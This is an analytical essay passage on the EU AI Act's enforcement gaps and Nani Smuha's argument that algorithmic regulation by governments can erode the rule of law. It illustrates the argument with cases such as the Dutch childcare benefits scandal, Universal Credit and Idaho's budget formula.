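| Complaints | Both: let people complain to the authorities. Response: add a right to redress. Article: let anyone go to court. | Under Article 85, any person or organisation can complain to the supervising authority. The Act adds no right to compensation or to go to court if the authority does nothing. |
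| Explanations | Response: give affected people reasons and the information that deployers receive. Article: let anyone request information. | Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly harms them, if it relied on a high-risk system from Annex III. There are exceptions. |
| Public participation | Response: a public say in the high-risk list, remaining risks and standards. Article: residents comment on planned systems. | An advisory forum of stakeholders, but no such rights for the public. |
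| Independent monitoring | Response: more outside checks before use. Article: a public agency that studies AI's effects on society. | Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents and, if these are insufficient, a test of the system. The AI Office has gained powers, but no agency has the task Smuha described. |

Individuals gained the most. The rejected applicant, who had no rights under the proposal, can now complain and will be able to ask the city what part the software played in the decision. The public gained much less, and the Act still lacks most of the protection that Smuha's article sought for society. The 2021 response may have had little to do with the gains, since Parliament and many civil society groups wanted similar changes.

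In 2021 the group warned that lawmakers would need to pass a new regulation each time they wanted to ban another practice, and that this could take years. The new ban on non-consensual sexual images, now in force according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026), did need a new regulation. That regulation took only about eight months from proposal to publication, but its main purpose was to postpone other rules.

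The final Act is weaker than the proposal in one respect. When a system has a use on the high-risk list, Article 6(3) lets the company providing it be the first to judge whether it poses a significant risk. If the company decides it does not, it can avoid the high-risk requirements. The 2024 text required the company to document its reasons and, under Article 49(2), register the system. It also excluded systems that profile people, so the company selling welfare software could not use this exemption.

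### The verdict of 2025

In their 2025 chapter, Smuha and Yeung were proud that Europe had chosen binding rules, but found it hard to say that the adopted Act offered much more than "motherhood and apple pie", meaning things that nobody could oppose. They expected its principles to remain mostly aspirations.

Smuha mainly wrote the sections on the Act's history and content, but the pessimism rests largely on the enforcement section, which Yeung mainly wrote. Yeung argues that standards bodies hold much of the real power. The presumption of conformity gives most companies a reason to follow the official standards, so in practice these standards will determine how well the law protects people. Yet engineers and computer scientists write most of these standards, and few of them have training in human rights law.

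Yeung also doubts that anyone could write such a standard well. The standards bodies' rules call for requirements that a tester can verify objectively. A tester can measure the strength of a cable, but whether an interference with privacy is justified depends on who is interfering, why, and in what circumstances. Companies might also claim to follow a standard without doing so, and an authority would probably not notice unless it already had reason to suspect a risk.

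This is a strong argument about rights, but it applies less well to some parts of the standards. Testers can check whether software keeps logs or measure how its error rates differ between groups, and a court could use the results when deciding whether an interference was justified. The chapter also understates what changed after 2021. It describes the flaws in the enforcement system as "unaltered", although it mentions the new right to complain in half a sentence and the right to an explanation in a footnote. This may be partly because Yeung drew heavily on a lecture from September 2022, before Parliament and the Council had settled their positions.

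Smuha and Yeung expected no evidence of the Act's effectiveness until the end of 2026. The postponement means evidence on the main high-risk duties can't exist before December 2027. They also warned that national parliaments will mostly be unable to fill gaps in the meantime, because the Act is meant to set uniform rules for the whole EU market.

### The case that the Act demands too much

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks by contrast that the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems. She also thinks the 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time. Smuha and Yeung could agree with her about the changes, since a later deadline does not fix a weak enforcement system.

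The Act's other critics partly support this view. The 2021 response called the requirement for complete, error-free training data potentially unrealistic. Smuha and Yeung acknowledge that a fixed list can include harmless systems as well as miss dangerous ones, and that small companies will probably find compliance harder than large ones. A law can also be both burdensome and ineffective. The welfare company might spend months on documents that no outsider reads, without any benefit to the applicant.

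Part of the disagreement is therefore about facts. Once the duties apply, researchers can study what compliance costs, how many useful systems companies abandon because of it, and how many harmful ones pass self-assessment. If self-assessment caught nearly all serious faults, the practical case for outside inspectors would be much weaker.

Even then, the objection to companies judging their own effects on people's rights would apply, because it concerns who is entitled to decide as well as who decides correctly. Someone who sees rights as strict limits will want the company or the city to justify an interference before it happens, while someone who sees them as important interests among others will give more weight to the benefits people lose when a useful system is never introduced. Evidence about costs can inform this choice between values but can't settle it.

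Smuha and colleagues admitted in 2021 that some of their proposals for stronger rules might exceed the powers the Commission had relied on, and asked it to put those proposals into another law if necessary. Smuha and Yeung later noted that even the adopted Act might be open to legal challenge, because its internal market basis may not cover rules on how public authorities use AI. A court could annul parts of the Act on that ground, and adding more duties for public authorities on the same legal basis could increase that risk.

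## How automated government can weaken the rule of law

In *Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha asked what happens to law when governments use AI and simpler software to apply it. She calls this practice algorithmic regulation. The term covers any algorithmic system that a public authority uses to make an official decision or to help an official make one. It includes basic programs that follow fixed rules, such as the formula that set Idaho's disability budgets, as well as systems that learn from data.

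### Rule of law and rule by law

The rule of law means that legal rules limit what a government can do to people. It becomes rule by law when the government still acts through legal rules but those rules no longer protect anyone from it. One example is a state that passes a clear statute against a minority and enforces it exactly as written. A less obvious example is an authority that applies an ordinary rule so rigidly that it ruins people who acted in good faith.

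Smuha (2024), in *The Rule of Law*, takes six principles from EU law and from the work of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation to which all EU states belong:

- *Legality.* Authorities obey the law, act only where it gives them the power to, and keep their measures proportionate.
- *Legal certainty.* Rules are clear, public and stable enough for people to plan their lives.
- *No arbitrary power.* Officials use their discretion within limits and for proper reasons.
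- *Equality before the law.* The same rules apply to everyone, without unjustified discrimination.
- *Judicial review.* People can ask an independent court to examine what the government did to them.
- *Separation of powers.* Parliament and the courts can keep the executive in check.

Philosophers disagree about whether "the rule of law" should include this much. Joseph Raz objected that if it means the rule of good law, explaining it requires a complete social philosophy and the term has no useful function. On a narrower view like his, a state that persecutes a minority through clear, public statutes may violate human rights without violating the rule of law. Smuha replies that European states have already accepted the wider definition in binding commitments, which settles the matter for EU law but leaves the philosophical disagreement open. Someone who prefers the narrow view could still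 accept much of her argument, because secret rules and unpredictable benefits are incompatible with that view too.

### Turning law into code

Suppose a law says that unemployed people lose their benefit if they turn down a job within a "reasonable" travelling time. A caseworker can ask about children, disabilities and the last bus home. Software needs something it can calculate, so a developer sets the limit at 90 minutes each way, according to the public transport timetable. A father turns down a job 85 minutes away because his child's nursery would close before he got back, and the software stops his benefit.

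A ministry official may have chosen the 90-minute limit, or a contractor may have copied it from an earlier project, but Parliament did not set it. The caseworker may have no way to override it. If the father appeals and wins, the court corrects his case, but the limit stays in the software and still applies to everyone else.

Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, makes the same point with a Belgian rule that lets migrants apply for a residence permit in "exceptional circumstances". Legislators left the term open to cover events they had not foreseen. A rule-based program would recognise only the circumstances its developers had thought of or wanted to include. A system that learns from data might instead decide the father's case from patterns among people who resemble him, although the law requires a decision based on his own situation.

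Officials can make this mistake without software. Smuha cites a case in which an authority refused protection to someone who had fled an armed conflict, because the number of casualties was too low relative to the local population. The EU's Court of Justice warned that authorities relying on such a figure could deny protection to people who needed it.

A fixed limit does have advantages. Claimants can tell whether they meet it, and a parliament could debate a 90-minute limit in public and write it into the statute. The stronger objection is therefore to a limit that someone chose out of public view and that nobody can easily correct.

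### The five pathologies

Smuha groups the dangers into five "pathologies", which tend to reinforce one another. Under the *primacy of techno-rationality*, authorities treat applying the law as a technical problem and put efficiency ahead of justice. Britain's Universal Credit system recalculated benefits every month from up-to-date earnings data, but did not allow for how often employers paid their staff. Someone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so at least one month contains two. The system could then count twice the usual earnings for that month and cut the benefit, although the person's wage had not changed. These swings in payments pushed some people into debt or to food banks.

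Smuha's term *supremacy of coders* means that discretion moves from trained officials to the people who design the system. In Idaho, the budget formula gave people less money for some of their more serious needs. Needing full help with eating lowered a person's budget by $5,715. No legislator had asked for that, and a human assessor would have noticed that it made no sense. The label is a little misleading, though, because developers often do what a ministry or an employer tells them to. Smuha herself says the power may belong to whoever pays their salaries.

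The *automation of legalism* removes the flexibility that keeps strict rules fair. In 2006, Indiana launched a plan to automate eligibility checks for welfare programmes. The new system treated almost any departure from its procedure, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate, and denied the benefit. Caseworkers could not easily correct this. Smuha thinks leaving the final decision to an official may not help much, since people with heavy caseloads and performance targets tend to accept the system's recommendations.

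When outsiders can't see these choices, a *deficit of accountability* follows. Elise Degrave, a Belgian law professor who specialises in public information law, repeatedly tried to obtain documents about OASIS, a system for detecting social security fraud. One reason the authorities gave for refusing was that a document could be a "source of misunderstanding". In London, Hackney council withheld the operating manuals for software that identified children at risk of maltreatment, because disclosure might damage the developer's commercial interests.

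The last pathology, *systemic vulnerability*, concerns what a later government can do with the same infrastructure. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release immigrants. After Donald Trump first became president and ordered a stricter policy, the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations. The order already told officials to detain people, but the software change made exceptions harder. Belgium expanded the use of its number-plate cameras more gradually. The government installed them after the 2016 terror attacks to catch terrorists and other criminals, then also used them to enforce unpaid traffic fines and eventually tax debts and overdue alimony.

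Smuha deliberately chose examples that show a risk, and she took them from democracies. The examples prove that such failures happen under elected governments with working courts, but not how common the failures are. She does not claim that every use of algorithmic regulation causes them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Smuha's most important case combines a harsh policy with software that helped to spread it. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare allowance in advance to nearly everyone who applied, and checked the details later. It became much stricter after a large criminal fraud came to light in 2013. Under the law, a parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery" if a later revision produced a sum to recover. The authority took this to mean that parents who could not document the hours of care or their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they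 had acted in good faith.

Under this reading, a mother who had received 9,000 euros but could not prove that she had paid 300 euros of her own would have to repay all 9,000. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families. Many fell into serious financial hardship, and the authorities took some children away from their parents.

The algorithmic system helped the tax authority choose targets and investigate far more people, but officials adopted the all-or-nothing rule. The law did not clearly require that rule, since the phrase "the entire amount of the recovery" leaves open how large the recovery should be. Judges then failed to correct the officials. A parliamentary committee found that the administrative courts had helped perpetuate a "ruthless application" of the law that went beyond what it prescribed. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional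 law, concluded that several Dutch authorities had violated the rule of law.

Without the software, the authority would probably have investigated fewer families, but each would have faced the same ruinous demand. If it had used the software with a proportionate rule, it would still have checked more families, some perhaps unfairly chosen, but the mother would have owed closer to 300 euros than 9,000. Most of the harm to each family therefore came from the policy, while the software increased the number of families harmed.

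Smuha largely agrees, and says that authorities can be legalistic without algorithms. She adds that such systems make it impossible to assess individual cases soundly, which goes further than this case supports, because here the officials had refused to make such an assessment. The case does show that good institutions are not enough protection. As the Progressive Post's favourable review of the book notes, the rule of law can erode in this way even in countries that score highest on measures of democracy.

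### Deliberate misuse

The Dutch government did not set out to undermine the rule of law. In *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2026) describes a second scenario, in which a government uses automation to push through illiberal policies while claiming to make the state more efficient, and briefly mentions two examples.

One example is the US Department of Government Efficiency, which the second Trump administration set up to cut spending. According to Smuha, it relied on algorithmic systems to terminate research grants related to equity and diversity. The decision to cut such grants was political, and officials could have carried it out by hand. Software makes a difference if it allows a small staff to cancel grants without anyone reading the projects properly. Researchers would then find it hard to learn why they had lost their funding, and a court would have little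 reasoning to review.

The other is Hungary's plan to use facial recognition against Pride gatherings. A 2025 law banned such events and allowed the police to use the technology to identify attendees. This comes closer to textbook rule by law, because parliament supplied the legal basis. The ban would be objectionable even without the software, but the software could make it feasible to identify thousands of marchers, which officers could never do one by one. The threat of identification may also keep people at home even if the police never carry it out.

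### Why EU safeguards fall short

The EU has some tools for disciplining governments and others for regulating technology. Smuha (2024), in *Conclusions*, finds that neither set deals properly with governments that misuse technology.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union | The other governments can suspend a state's voting rights for serious and persistent breaches of EU values. | The threshold is very high, and the damage comes first. |
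| Infringement procedures | The Commission can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law. | They also come after the breach, and critics say the Commission uses its powers too little. |
| Conditionality Regulation | The EU can withhold money when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. | It was not designed to check algorithmic systems before use. |
| Data protection law | People have rights over the use of their personal data, including in automated decisions. | It focuses on individuals, and many authorities lack the resources to enforce it. |
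| AI Act | High-risk systems must meet requirements before use. | It treats public authorities much like companies, and probably prevents states from adding stricter rules. |

The common problem is that a judgment against an authority may come too late, after it has built a system and dismissed the staff who used to do the work. The AI Act requires checks in advance, but the 2026 amendment postponed most of them. The Act's ban on most police use of live facial recognition in public places already applies, but the national authorities that have to enforce it may be reluctant to confront their own government.

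The EU also pays for some of the infrastructure that worries Smuha. States had to include digital projects in their plans to receive money from its pandemic recovery fund, and those projects could include AI for public services and decision-making. Smuha concludes that the EU's digital policy and its rule-of-law policy seem to pursue "fundamentally antagonistic ends". This is a fair description where the EU funds a system without asking how it will affect the rule of law, but it is too strong in general, since a well-designed system can help people obtain benefits they are owed.

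Her study leaves out national constitutional and administrative law, which she recommends for further research. The omission matters because national courts can sometimes do what the EU's tools can't. In the SyRI case, for example, Dutch judges ruled against the legislation behind an entire fraud detection system.

The book's remedies are deliberately general. In the case of the 90-minute limit, they could give citizens a say in whether to automate the decision. The employment office would publish the limit and its reasons, and caseworkers would have the time and authority to make exceptions. A court could strike down the limit for everyone, and a civil society organisation could bring the case without first finding someone who had lost a benefit. Smuha also wants better training for officials, judges and legislators, and asks the Commission to cover algorithmic regulation in its monitoring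 of the rule of law. For some kinds of decision, she thinks governments may have to rule out automation.

Handling exceptions takes staff time, and governments often automate because they are short of staff. The book acknowledges that human decision-making may need more resources. A finance ministry that bought the software to save money will probably be reluctant to fund them.

### Are human officials any better?

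Officials can be careless, prejudiced or corrupt. A caseworker who can bend a rule for one person can also refuse to do so for someone they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* says that one common demand of the rule of law is that norms be clear enough that people are not at the mercy of official discretion. Smuha accepts that automation could in theory serve this aim, since software applies the same rule everywhere and makes it harder for officials to do illegal favours.

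Poland's labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into profiles, partly because local offices had been doing this inconsistently. The Polish organisation Panoptykon found that the results still varied strongly between offices, in part because officials explained the questions differently. This complicates both the argument that automation makes decisions consistent and the theory of automated legalism, which would suggest that software eliminates the influence of individual officials.

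Smuha's examples lack a comparison with decisions made before automation. Researchers would need to know how often officials made wrong decisions, how often the software did so afterwards, and how many people managed to get the errors corrected. Even if software makes fewer mistakes on average, the best reason to worry is that a single fault can affect many people. A fault in a Swedish system wrongly stopped benefits for about 70,000 unemployed people, which no single caseworker could have done. One repair can in principle also fix a fault for everyone, but Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak point out, in work that Smuha cites, that errors spread easily when agencies exchange data and corrections do not.

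Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, is more optimistic. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From legal scarcity to legal abundance*, he discusses *Superjustice*, a 2026 book in which he and Samuel Becher argue that AI could end the scarcity of justice. He thinks legal scholars have become too pessimistic, though he also discusses what should remain human in a courtroom. Alarie has a commercial interest in the subject as chief executive of Blue J, a legal AI company.

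Cheap legal help could ease Smuha's threshold problem. Someone who would never pay a lawyer to recover 20 euros might use an AI assistant to prepare an appeal for one euro. The authority would then have to answer claims that it can now safely ignore. People could get this benefit even if officials, rather than software, made the original decision.

Alarie also says that many objections to his earlier work were about what computers could do, and that ChatGPT made them seem "quaint". Language models also affect Smuha's argument that code is rigid because developers can't foresee every situation. Her argument is true of a 90-minute limit, but a language model doesn't need such a limit, because it can read the father's letter about the nursery and assess whether the journey is reasonable.

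That weakens the claim that automation must lead to legalism, but it leaves open who controls the system. An agency could change the model's instructions as quickly as the US immigration agency removed "release" from its tool. The father might also find a model's judgement harder to challenge than a number, because with a number he could at least see that 85 is less than 90.

### Generative AI and judges

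Smuha discusses some of these possibilities in *Poetic justice in the age of (Generative) AI*, an article about courts. Its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026). She starts from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea of "poetic justice", according to which a good judge needs imagination and emotional understanding as well as legal knowledge, and treats each party as an individual with dignity.

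Traditional AI seems a poor fit for this ideal. Smuha argues that generative AI, which can imitate some human qualities, might help judges approach it but could also undermine it. The overall effect can't be determined in general, because it depends heavily on a system's design and purpose and on how courts use it. A judge in an eviction case might, for instance, ask a model to describe the dispute from the tenant's point of view and notice a hardship the legal papers barely mention. Another judge might ask the same model for a draft judgment and sign it after a quick look.

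Smuha suggests targeted regulation and a "frictional" approach to design and use, which means building in some resistance so that judges don't simply accept what the system produces. For example, a court might require judges to write down their provisional view before they see the system's output. This would take time, so a court that bought the system to clear a backlog would be tempted to drop the requirement.
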